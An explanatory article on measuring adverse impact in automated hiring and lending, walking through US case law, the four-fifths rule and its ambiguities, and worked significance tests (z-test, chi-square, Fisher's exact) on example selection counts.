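# Statistical tests for adverse impact in automated hiring and lending, and the dispute over the four-fifths rule

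## What adverse impact is and why it has to be measured

Adverse impact is a substantially lower rate of favourable decisions for one group than for another. The term comes from American employment practice, where lawyers, psychologists and statisticians have argued since the 1970s about how to measure it. Analysts now apply the same measurements to software that screens job applicants and approves loans.

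Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a warehouse supervisor's job, half from men and half from women, and uses a model to decide which ones a recruiter will read. The model has no field for sex, but it rejects anyone whose work history has a break of more than a year. If 10% of the men and 30% of the women have such a break, because more of the women have left paid work to look after children, the model passes 180 of the 200 men and 140 of the 200 women. Women are rejected at three times the men's rate, and removing names and photographs from the applications wouldn't change that, because the model doesn't use them.

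A hiring tool can learn a rule like that from data without anyone writing it. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, says in its 2023 guidance document *Select Issues* that developers of AI hiring tools typically rely in part on the computer's own analysis of data to determine the criteria. A model that learns from an employer's past hires can give weight to a career break, a postcode or a hobby simply because it correlated with being hired in the past. The EEOC's examples of AI hiring tools include résumé scanners that look for keywords, chatbots that turn away candidates who lack a set requirement, and video-interview software that rates facial expressions and speech patterns.

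In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns that automated hiring systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows also argues that the data behind these systems don't sufficiently represent all workers. That may or may not be true of a given product, but an analyst can start to check without examining the model, by counting who applied and who got through.

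### Adverse impact, disparate impact and disparate treatment

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), issued jointly by four federal agencies, define adverse impact as "a substantially different rate of selection" that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. Adverse impact is a statistical disparity. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice that produces such a disparity is unlawful unless the employer or lender can justify the practice.

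Official documents often treat the two as the same. The EEOC uses them as synonyms in *Select Issues*. Section 3 of the Guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (1978), treats a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it (broadly, gathered evidence that it measures what the job needs) or met a further set of conditions. The difference still matters in practice. In the warehouse example, anyone can find the adverse impact by counting, but the employer may still be within the law if people with unbroken work histories really do make better supervisors.

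Disparate treatment is the older and more familiar idea of intentional discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court treated disparate treatment and adverse impact as separate prohibitions in the same statute. A model that subtracted points from women's scores would be disparate treatment, and a plaintiff who found that rule in the code would have little need for statistical evidence.

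### *Griggs* and the three legal steps

Disparate impact entered American law with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Black employees of a North Carolina power station brought the case. The station had 95 workers, 14 of them Black, and until 1965 the company had confined its Black workers there to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four operating departments. Title VII, the employment chapter of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect on July 2, 1965. That day the company began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests, as well as have a high-school diploma, for jobs outside Labor. Workers already in Labor could transfer out with a diploma or, from September, by passing the two tests. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so the tests alone would have failed about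 half of all graduates.

The Court of Appeals found no intention to discriminate and let the requirements stand. The Supreme Court reversed. It accepted that the company, which paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, might have meant well. But it held that good intent does not make tests lawful if they act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job.

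The statistics in *Griggs* fill one footnote. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. On a battery that included the two aptitude tests Duke Power used, 58% of white test-takers passed, against 6% of Black test-takers. The first pair of figures comes from the 1960 census and the second from an EEOC decision in another case, so neither describes applicants to Duke Power. The opinion contains no significance test, and perhaps none seemed necessary with gaps that wide. The Court also set no threshold for how wide a gap has to be. It wrote of requirements that disqualify Black applicants at "a substantially higher rate", which leaves open whether rates of 50% and 41% differ enough.

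Duke Power lost because it could not justify its requirements. One of its vice presidents testified that the company adopted them because it believed they would improve the workforce. The company had made no meaningful study of whether they did, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do the work satisfactorily and win promotions. The Court added that Title VII forbids "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barriers, but does not guarantee anyone a job or require employers to prefer less qualified applicants.

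*Griggs* thus supplied two stages of argument, a statistical showing and a business defence. Colosimo (2010), in *A Primer on Adverse Impact Analysis*, a guide for federal contractors, traces a third to *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), in which the Supreme Court took up the question of alternatives with less impact. Congress wrote all three into *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* when it amended the statute in 1991:

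1. The person who complains must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Lawyers call a sufficient showing a prima facie case.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer manages that, the complainant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the employer's needs with less adverse impact, which the employer refuses to adopt.

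The U.S. Supreme Court and Congress disagreed over who has the burden of proof. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court held that at the second step an employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the burden of persuasion stays with the complainant. The 1991 amendments put the burden of persuasion back on the employer. They also tie the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision.

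At the second step, the warehouse employer would need evidence that career breaks predict poor supervision. At the third, a rejected applicant might propose that the model count total years of experience, regardless of breaks, and show that this predicts performance about as well while advancing more women. The applicant would also have to show that the model caused the gap, rather than the interviews that follow it, unless the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis.

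Fair-lending law adopted the same structure, with a credit standard in place of the hiring test. The whole theory is now in dispute within the federal government. The US Office of Personnel Management (2026) has dropped the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations after the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unlawful. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the Guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

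Every statistical test of adverse impact serves only the first step, helping to decide whether the employer has to explain itself. Raghavan and Kim stress in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that such a test cannot establish whether discrimination occurred. A gap in selection rates does not show whether a career break matters in a warehouse job, or whether a better screen exists.

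That first step still matters, because if the statistical showing fails, the complaint fails and nobody examines the justification. Under the Guidelines, the agencies don't require a validity study for a procedure that has no adverse impact. Such studies are technical and expensive, so, as Raghavan and Kim point out, employers have strong incentives to avoid triggering scrutiny. This is why people on all sides have fought over how to calculate adverse impact.

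### Chance and size

An analyst who has the counts wants to know whether the gap could be due to chance and whether it is large enough to matter. Raghavan and Kim use two imaginary firms to show why the rates alone are not enough to judge whether it could be chance. Both firms hired 30% of the men who applied and 20% of the women. Firm 1 hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, while Firm 2 hired three of ten men and two of ten women. If Firm 2 had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its rates would have been 30% for women and 20% for men.

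Statisticians begin with a null hypothesis, which they test against the data. Here it is the assumption that a person's sex did not affect their chance of selection. The p-value is the probability, if that assumption is true, of a gap at least as large as the one in the data.

An analyst could test the gap at Firm 2 by writing "hired" on five cards and "rejected" on fifteen, shuffling them, and dealing ten to the men and ten to the women. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance produces a gap at least as wide as the real one. For Firm 2 it always does, because five hires cannot split evenly between two groups of ten. The p-value is 1, and the data give no reason to doubt the null hypothesis. For Firm 1 the pack has 200 cards, 50 of them marked "hired", and roughly one deal in seven produces a gap of ten hires or more in one direction or the other. So the gap at Firm 1 means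 more than the gap at Firm 2, as Raghavan and Kim say, but chance could still produce it fairly easily. By a common convention, analysts call a gap statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, or one deal in twenty.

Even when a program gives the same answer to the same application every time, the gap between groups depends partly on chance, because chance affects who applies. In another month, people with different work histories would have applied, and the gap would have been somewhat different.

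A test of this kind can give a false positive, which is a significant result where group membership made no difference, or a false negative, which is a failure to detect a real difference. Power is the probability that the test will detect a real difference of a given size, and it rises with the number of applicants and the size of the difference. Lowering the significance cut-off, say from 0.05 to 0.01, produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. After a false positive, an employer may have to pay to defend a harmless tool, whereas a false negative leaves applicants facing a screen that nobody has had to justify.

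The p-value is easy to misread as the probability that the gap arose by chance. If an auditor tests 1,000 screening tools, of which 900 are neutral and 100 put one group at a disadvantage, using a test with 50% power and a cut-off of 0.05, about 45 of the neutral tools will show a significant gap by chance. The test will also detect about 50 of the harmful ones. Nearly half of the 95 significant results are then false alarms, although each has a p-value below 0.05. How far to trust a significant result depends on the test's power and on how common harmful tools are, neither of which can be read from the p-value.

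A small p-value also doesn't mean the gap is large. Colosimo warns that with enough applicants, small differences in selection rates easily become statistically significant. Whether a gap is large enough to matter, which specialists call practical significance, is a separate judgment that they still have to make however much data they have.

### Three sets of numbers

The three cases below show how the two questions differ. The selection rate is the number selected divided by the number considered. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the reference group's. The reference group is usually the one with the highest rate, which is group A in all three cases.

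| Example | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 applicants | 300 of 600 (50%) | 164 of 400 (41%) | 0.82 |
| 30 applicants | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 |
| 100,000 applicants | 30,000 of 60,000 (50%) | 19,600 of 40,000 (49%) | 0.98 |

Only the 30-applicant example fails the four-fifths rule, the rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines that an impact ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact. It is also the example where the disparity affects the fewest people. If group B had been selected at group A's rate, two more of its members would have been selected in the 30-applicant example, 36 more in the 1,000-applicant example, and 400 more in the 100,000-applicant example, where the two rates are nearly equal.

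## Counting decisions and computing the four-fifths ratio

The impact ratio takes one line of arithmetic, but the analyst has to make several decisions before calculating it. Cohen, Aamodt and Dunleavy (2010) drew on a panel of 70 psychologists, economists, lawyers and former officials for *Technical Advisory Committee Report on Best Practices in Adverse Impact Analyses*, and they note that even professionals in the same organization often disagree about how to run these analyses.

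### Who counts as an applicant

The denominator of a selection rate is the number of applicants. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers that the agencies behind the Uniform Guidelines first issued in 1979, describes an applicant as someone who has indicated an interest in being considered for a job. Depending on the employer, people may show that interest by filling in a form or just by asking.

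The count excludes people who withdraw, whether they announce it or just stop replying. This can change the result a good deal. In the 1,000-applicant example, 236 members of group B did not get through. If 40 of them had quit before the model scored them, B's rate would be 164 of 360, or 46%, and the impact ratio would be 0.91 instead of 0.82.

Withdrawals are not always easy to identify. Someone who gives up halfway through a 90-minute online assessment has left voluntarily, but the employer chose its length. The agencies partly anticipated this problem in their answer, where they also say that standards which disproportionately discourage one group may need to be justified, and tell employers to keep records on everyone who was an applicant at any stage.

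People who never apply are harder to account for. Suppose the warehouse employer from the previous section printed its rule in the advertisement, so that the 20 men and 60 women with long career breaks did not apply. The model would then pass all 180 remaining men and all 140 remaining women, for an impact ratio of 1.00. When the rule was hidden inside the model, it kept out the same 80 people, but the ratio was 0.78.

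Online recruitment also makes it unclear when a person in a database becomes an applicant. The agencies drafted extra answers on this, which remain proposals. Under the draft, a job seeker becomes an applicant once the employer has acted to fill a particular position and the person has both followed the employer's standard procedure and shown interest in that position. In one of the EEOC's examples, an internet and cable company searches its own database, finds 200 people who could work in New York, and asks whether they want either of two vacancies there. A hundred say yes in time, and all of them count in the denominator, although the company interviews only 25.

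Most of the software's rejections may happen in the search, before anyone counts as an applicant. In another of the draft examples, a printing firm searches its database for people with two years' experience and finds 120, of whom 50 properly apply. The applicant counts can't show whether the two-year requirement excluded one group at a higher rate, because they leave out everyone who failed it. The agencies suggest testing the requirement against census or labour-force data instead, which in practice means comparing the share of each group in the area that has two years of printing experience.

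In 2005 the Labor Department adopted a narrower definition for federal contractors, which left out online job seekers who lacked the basic qualifications. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that rule in January 2025. Any such definition has the same weakness as the printing firm's count, because if a program decides who has the basic qualifications, the people it rejects never enter the denominator.

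Duplicate applications can also distort the ratio. Under the draft answers, a person who sends the same résumé to every opening on a site, or has an automated tool do it, is not automatically an applicant for each one. An analyst who works from a raw log can easily count submissions instead of people. If one rejected member of group B in the 30-applicant example had applied three times, B's rate would appear to be 3 in 12, and the ratio would fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

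The agencies ask employers to calculate the ratio only for groups that make up about 2% or more of the local labour force, the applicants or, for promotions, the employer's own workforce.

### One step or the whole process

Hiring usually takes several steps, and the software may handle only one of them. If the reference group is the same throughout, the ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose a résumé screen, an online test and an interview each have an impact ratio of 0.90. Each ratio is above 0.80, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.73.

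A later step can also offset an earlier step's adverse impact. The U.S. Department of Labor and the other agencies addressed this in section 4C of the Guidelines, under the heading "the bottom line". The employer first tests the total selection process for a job, then tests each component if the total process shows adverse impact. Otherwise, the agencies will usually leave the components alone. They made exceptions for procedures that perpetuate job assignments from a discriminatory past, and for requirements that courts have found unrelated to the work, such as minimum heights or a clean arrest record.

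The bottom line was a policy about where to spend enforcement money. The EEOC's questions and answers say that the policy is not a rule of law and does not apply when the agency investigates an individual's complaint. Employers still hoped that courts would accept it as a defence, and the Supreme Court ruled on that question in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982).

Connecticut's welfare department required employees seeking permanent posts as supervisors to pass a written examination before it would consider them further. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), and of 259 white candidates, 206 passed (80%). The impact ratio was 0.68. Four Black employees who had been provisional supervisors sued after failing the examination. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 11 Black and 35 white candidates from the list of those who had passed. It promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5%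 of the white candidates who took the examination, so the Black promotion rate was 1.7 times the white rate.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was no defence. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects individual employees, and that promoting other Black candidates does not help those shut out by an unjustified test. Justice Powell, in dissent, replied that disparate impact is a claim about groups. Since plaintiffs prove it with group figures, he argued, employers should be able to answer it with group figures for the whole process. He also feared that employers would abandon tests and hire by quota.

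Powell's objection has some logical force, but the majority's rule is the law. Section 4C was nevertheless still in the 2016 edition of the regulations. If a résumé screener rejects one group's members far more often, the employer can't rely on recruiters having corrected the balance at interview, so an auditor needs counts of who entered the screener and who passed it. The EEOC counted this way in its 2023 guidance on hiring software, where a worked example treats applicants as selected if they advance to the next round after a personality test that an algorithm scores.

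### Applicants who leave the form blank

An analyst can't compute a rate for a group without knowing who belongs to it. The Guidelines call for records by sex and by race or ethnic group, and the EEOC's questions and answers allow several ways of collecting this information. An employer may note what it sees when people apply in person. For online applications, the practical method is a voluntary form, which the employer must keep separate from the application and must not use in the decision.

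Employers still have to keep these records. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that on June 24, 2026 the White House's regulatory office renewed the requirement, unchanged, until June 30, 2029. The requirement may end sooner if the proposal to rescind the Guidelines is adopted.

Many applicants decline to answer. The simplest treatment is to leave them out of both the numerator and the denominator, but this can distort the ratio if, within a group, the people who decline get through at a different rate from those who answer. In the 1,000-applicant example, suppose 60 of the rejected members of group B had left the form blank and everyone else had filled it in. The analyst would calculate B's rate as 164 of 340, or 48%, and the ratio as 0.96, when the true ratio is 0.82.

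An analyst can test how much missing race data could matter by assigning the unknown candidates in the most extreme ways possible and recomputing the ratio. Connecticut's records in *Teal* included 15 candidates of unknown race, nine of whom passed the examination. The assumption most favourable to the state is that all nine who passed were Black and all six who failed were white. The Black pass rate would then be 35 of 57 and the white rate 206 of 265, for a ratio of 0.79. On the opposite assumption, the ratio is 0.60. The examination therefore fails the four-fifths rule whatever the race of those 15 people.

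That works because fewer than 5% of the candidates were of unknown group. If the 1,000-applicant example had another 200 people of unknown group, 90 of them selected, the possible results would range from a ratio of 0.57 to group B having the higher selection rate. With one applicant in six unidentified, the counts alone can't show whether the ratio is below four-fifths, and the analyst needs either better records or an assumption about which groups the unidentified people belong to. Lenders, who are often not allowed to ask about race, commonly estimate it from names and addresses.

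### Turning scores into decisions

The four-fifths ratio is computed from a yes-or-no decision for each person, but many models produce a score. Somebody has to choose a cut-off, and the ratio depends heavily on that choice.

Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 60 in group A and 55 in group B and a standard deviation of 10 in both. About two-thirds of each group therefore score within ten points of the group's average. The model and the applicants are the same in every row of the table below.

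| Cut-off score | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 93.3% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 70 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.42 |

The same model passes the four-fifths rule comfortably when an employer only wants to weed out the weakest applicants, but fails it badly when an employer has a great many applicants for each job. This is a reason to be wary when a vendor reports that its product "passes four-fifths". The EEOC's 2023 guidance suggests that buyers ask whether the vendor relied on the four-fifths rule or on a standard such as statistical significance. They might also ask what cut-off the vendor assumed and whether it is close to the one they will use.

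Sometimes nobody sets an explicit cut-off. If a recruiter reads applications in order of score and stops after 50, the cut-off is the fiftieth person's score, which will vary from month to month. The analyst can then count those 50 applicants as selected. If recruiters see every score and weigh it with other factors, there is no cut-off, and the analyst has to choose one or more. New York City's audit law avoids this choice by comparing the share of each group that scores above the median.

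Under the Guidelines, an employer has to defend its choice of cut-off. Section 5H of the text adopted by the U.S. Department of Labor and other agencies says cut-offs should normally match reasonable expectations of proficiency in the workforce. It allows a higher cut-off where people below it would have little chance of getting the job, but tells the employer to consider the degree of adverse impact. Section 5G adds that evidence good enough to justify using a test as pass or fail may not be good enough to justify ranking people by their scores. In the table, a firm's ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.42 when it moves from rejecting only the lowest scorers to selecting only the top few. Evidence that very low scorers do the job badly wouldn't show that a score of 75 predicts better work than a score of 65.

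### Computing the ratio

The analyst then divides group B's selection rate by group A's, which gives 0.41 ÷ 0.50 = 0.82 in the 1,000-applicant example and 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 in the 30-applicant example.

With more than two groups, each group's ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. An example in the EEOC's questions and answers has hiring rates of 60% for white applicants, 51% for Black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indians. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. A ratio of exactly 0.80 passes, so the agencies find adverse impact only against American Indians.

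Computer scientists have adopted a slightly different formula. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how a definition common in algorithmic fairness research and software toolkits replaced the group with the highest rate with the majority group. These are often the same group, but in *Teal* the final promotion rates were 22.9% for Black candidates and 13.5% for white candidates. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate, as the computer scientists' formula does, gives 1.70 and indicates no adverse impact. Under the Guidelines, the white rate is divided by the Black rate, which gives 0.59, well below four-fifths. The computer scientists' version also counts a ratio of exactly 0.80 as a failure. Watkins and colleagues' more serious objection is that the definition omits the rest of the regulation, including its guidance on when to disregard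 the ratio.

### Section 4D

Section 4D of the Guidelines states the four-fifths rule in one sentence. Federal enforcement agencies will "generally" treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally will not if it is above four-fifths. Most of what follows in the section qualifies that sentence.

A gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", so the 1,000-applicant example could be adverse impact despite its ratio of 0.82. A passing gap can also be adverse impact if the employer's own actions have discouraged one group from applying, as with the career-break rule in the warehouse advertisement. The EEOC repeated both points in 2023 and warned that it might not accept a passing ratio as sufficient proof that a tool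 is lawful.

A gap that fails the rule may also not be adverse impact. Section 4D excuses differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant, which might well cover the 30-applicant example. It also makes an exception when special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. Suppose the employer in the 1,000-applicant example runs a campaign that brings in 100 more applicants from group B, many of them new to the work, and selects 15 of them. The number selected from group B rises from 164 to 179, but the group's selection rate falls to 179 of 500, or 36%, and the impact ratio falls to 0.72. Without the exception, the rule would penalize the employer for a campaign that led it to hire more people from group B.

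When the ratio is low but the numbers are too small to rely on, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure used in the same way and in similar circumstances elsewhere. The second option matters for software because hundreds of employers may run the same product, but as the table of cut-offs suggests, two employers may not use it in the same way.

Section 4D also covers employers who keep no data. The agencies may then infer adverse impact if a group makes up a smaller share of the employer's workers in the job than of the relevant labour market.

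Bobko and Roth (2004), in *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact*, grant that the rule is intuitive and simple to calculate, but find many ambiguities in how the Guidelines define it and how people apply it. Section 4D, for example, doesn't define how small "small numbers" are, how untypical a pool has to be, or what "practical" significance means.

### Where 80 percent came from

The 80% figure is older than the federal Guidelines. In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing, and the state guidelines that resulted in 1972 included an 80% test. According to *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2006), a handbook by the testing consultant Dan Biddle, the test came from two compromises. Some members of the committee favoured 70% and others 90%. Members also wanted a statistical test as the main step, but doubted that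 the commission's enforcement staff could carry one out. If that account is right, nobody derived the number from data on selection rates.

In the EEOC's 1979 questions and answers, the federal agencies justified the four-fifths rule as easy to administer and a practical means of keeping enforcement attention on "serious discrepancies". They also argued that when an employer selects few people, a significance test will probably miss even a large real difference.

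One of the agencies' examples shows how severe that problem can be. An employer with 20 male and 10 female applicants hires three men and one woman. Even if it had hired four men and no women, the result would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If sex made no difference, chance alone would produce four male hires about 18% of the time (the number of ways to choose four people from the 20 men, divided by the number of ways to choose four from all 30).

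The convenience argument is out of date, since any laptop can now run the test in a moment. The small-sample argument still applies, but it is hard to reconcile with section 4D. The agencies preferred a ratio because small samples rarely reach statistical significance, yet they also provided that a low ratio from a small sample may not count if it isn't statistically significant. The provision for gathering evidence over a longer period reduces this conflict somewhat. In the meantime, the agencies would probably not contact the employer in the example, since they say its actual ratio of 0.67 rests on too few selections to call for a validity study.

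### When one person changes the answer

Suppose the employer in the 30-applicant example had selected one fewer applicant from group A and one more from group B. Group A would have 9 of 20 selected (45%) and group B would have 4 of 10 (40%). Changing the decisions on these two applicants would raise the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.89, from well below the four-fifths threshold to well above it.

With so few applicants, a single selection changes the ratio a lot. Group B has ten members, so each extra selection adds ten percentage points to its rate. If group A's rate stays at 50%, the ratio can be 0.60 or 0.80 but nothing in between. In the 1,000-applicant example, moving one selection from A to B raises the ratio only from 0.82 to 0.83, but moving three from B to A would bring it just below 0.80.

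The agencies' questions and answers include a check for whether one different hire would reverse the result. In the EEOC's example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), for a ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate just under 19%. The agencies say it is generally inappropriate to demand validity evidence or take enforcement action when a single swap like this would give the disadvantaged group the higher rate. But if the lower rate persists over time, it counts as adverse impact.

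An employer qualifies under this check only if one swap would reverse the gap. In the 30-applicant example, one swap raises the ratio from 0.60 to 0.89 but still leaves group B behind, at 40% against 45%. Putting group B ahead would take a second swap, so the employer doesn't qualify and has to argue instead that the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Selection rates and rejection rates

The four-fifths rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates, even in large samples. Suppose a background check passes 98% of group A and 90% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold. But the check rejects 2% of group A and 10% of group B, so members of group B are five times as likely to be rejected.

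Both descriptions are correct. As Watkins and colleagues note, replacing "yes" with "no" in the formula generally gives a different number. When nearly everyone in both groups passes, the ratio of their selection rates can't fall far below 1. If 98% of group A passes, the ratio drops below 0.80 only if the check rejects more than a fifth of group B. In the earlier table, the model with a cut-off of 40 rejects group B at almost three times group A's rate, but its impact ratio is 0.95.

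The agencies recognized that rejection rates can differ greatly even when the selection ratio is above four-fifths. In one of its answers, the EEOC supposes that a rule against hiring anyone with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic people nationwide and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would still treat the rule as having an adverse impact, because the sample is large enough for the difference to be statistically significant, and because being two and a half times as likely to be disqualified is a big enough difference to matter in practice. They judged the size of the gap by the rejection ratio instead of the selection ratio, but did not say when other analysts should do the same.

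When selection rates are low, the selection ratio makes small gaps look large. If a very competitive employer selects 2% of applicants from group A and 1% from group B, the ratio is 0.50 and the employer fails the four-fifths rule. At group A's rate, the employer would have selected ten more of every 1,000 applicants from group B. For the background check, which passes the rule with a ratio of 0.92, the same calculation gives 80 more per 1,000.

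## Tests of whether a gap could be chance

Section 4D of the Guidelines relies on statistical significance but doesn't name a test or a cut-off. Mitratech, which sells compliance software to employers, counts at least 22 tests for the same table of four numbers. Most analysts use either the z-test or Fisher's exact test, according to *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis* (Morgan, 2010). The chi-square test, which is also common, is another form of the z-test.

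All of them start from a table like this one, for the 1,000-applicant example.

| | Selected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Group B | 164 | 236 | 400 |
| Both | 464 | 536 | 1,000 |

They also share a null hypothesis, that group membership made no difference to anyone's chance of selection.

### The two-proportion z-test

The z-test compares the gap between two groups' selection rates with the gap that chance typically produces. The two rates are pA and pB, the numbers of applicants in each group are nA and nB, and the selection rate for all applicants combined is p.

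1. Compute the overall rate. Here p = 464 ÷ 1,000 = 0.464. If the null hypothesis is true, both groups share a single rate, and this is the best estimate of it.
2. Compute the standard error of the gap, which is roughly the size of a typical chance gap: √[p × (1 − p) × (1/nA + 1/nB)]. Here it is √[0.464 × 0.536 × (1/600 + 1/400)] = 0.0322, or about three percentage points.
3. Divide the actual gap by the standard error: z = (pA − pB) ÷ standard error = 0.09 ÷ 0.0322 = 2.80.
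4. Find the p-value from the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Under the null hypothesis, about 5% of z values lie more than 1.96 from zero in one direction or the other, and about 0.5% lie more than 2.80 from it. The p-value is therefore about 0.005.

So the gap is statistically significant, although the impact ratio of 0.82 passes the four-fifths rule. For the gap to count as adverse impact under section 4D, it would also have to be practically significant.

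Even specialists misinterpret the p-value. Morgan explains the 0.05 cut-off as a 95% probability that the finding did not occur by chance, the same error that the first section illustrated with 1,000 audited tools.

One of the test's two main assumptions is that the samples are large enough for the normal curve to be a good approximation. Under a common rule of thumb, each of the table's four inner cells should have an expected count of at least five. The expected count is the number of people who would be in that cell on average if the null hypothesis were true.

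The tests also assume that each applicant's outcome is independent of everyone else's, which is easier to violate than it looks. *What Happened in Hazelwood* (1984), an article on statistics in employment cases, gives an example. Suppose 40 of 100 people in one group pass and 60 of 100 in another. The gap is 2.83 standard errors. If the people come in clusters of four who pass or fail together, each group has only 25 independent outcomes, and the same 20-point gap is 1.41 standard errors, which isn't significant. Résumé software could plausibly produce such clusters, since people who copy the same template or use the same résumé writer may well get similar scores.

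### The chi-square test

The chi-square test uses the same information but works with counts instead of rates. The analyst first computes the expected count for each cell, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of applicants. For selections from group B, that is 400 × 464 ÷ 1,000 = 185.6. The actual figure is 164, a shortfall of 21.6. (The shortfall of 36 in the first section was larger because it compared group B with group A's rate. This one compares it with the overall rate.)

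Every cell is off by the same 21.6, because the totals don't change. The statistic is the sum over the four cells of (actual − expected)² ÷ expected:

21.6²/278.4 + 21.6²/321.6 + 21.6²/185.6 + 21.6²/214.4 = 7.82

This value is the square of z, apart from rounding, and the cut-off of 3.84 is the square of 1.96. For a table with two groups and two outcomes, the chi-square test and the two-sided z-test always give the same p-value and need the same assumptions. Chi-square is easier to extend to several groups, but squaring removes the sign, so the analyst has to check the rates to see which group did worse.

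### Fisher's exact test

In the 30-applicant example, the model selected 13 people. Group B has a third of the applicants, so its expected number of selections is 4.3, below the rule-of-thumb minimum of five. The normal curve may be inaccurate at that size, so analysts commonly use Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on it.

Fisher's test is the card-shuffling experiment from the first section, with exact counting in place of thousands of shuffles. Take 30 cards, mark 13 of them "selected", and deal ten to group B and twenty to group A. The probability that group B gets exactly x of the marked cards follows what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution, which Phipps, in *Inequalities Between Hypergeometric Tails*, writes out in general form. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, it is

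C(10, x) × C(20, 13 − x) ÷ C(30, 13)

For x = 3, the actual result, there are 120 ways to choose the three people from group B and 184,756 ways to choose the ten from group A. Multiplying these gives about 22.2 million selections with this result, out of 119.8 million possible selections, for a probability of 0.185. The other probabilities in the table are calculated the same way.

| Selected from B | Selected from A | Probability |
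|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.295 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.265 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.136 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.039 |
| 8 or more | 5 or fewer | 0.006 |

The one-sided p-value is the probability of a result at least this bad for group B if only chance is at work. Adding the first four rows gives 0.26. The two-sided p-value is usually the total probability of all outcomes no more likely than the actual one. This adds the last three rows, where group B does much better than group A, and gives 0.44. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide nearly half the time, so the result isn't statistically significant, even though the impact ratio of 0.60 is far below the four-fifths threshold.

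The ratio and the significance test therefore give different results in both examples. Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, complains that courts choose between the two methods, and that judges can pick whichever supports the view they already hold.

A p-value of 0.44 doesn't rule out adverse impact either. With 13 selections from 30 applicants, group B's shortfall would be statistically significant under Fisher's test only if the model had selected at most one of the group's ten members. If it had selected two from B and eleven from A, the impact ratio would be 0.36 and the p-value would still be 0.12. At this scale, an employer could use a seriously harmful screen for some time before any test detected it.

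### "Two or three standard deviations"

American lawyers tend to talk about standard deviations instead of p-values, a habit that dates from two 1977 Supreme Court decisions, neither of which was a disparate impact case.

In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a Mexican American defendant argued that Hidalgo County, Texas, had kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. They made up 79.1% of the population but only 339 of the 870 people the county summoned over 11 years. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court compared the summonses with random draws from the population. The expected number of Mexican Americans was 870 × 0.791, or about 688. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count usually strays from its expected value, was √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The actual number was about 29 standard deviations below the expected one. The Court wrote that, as a general rule for large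 samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

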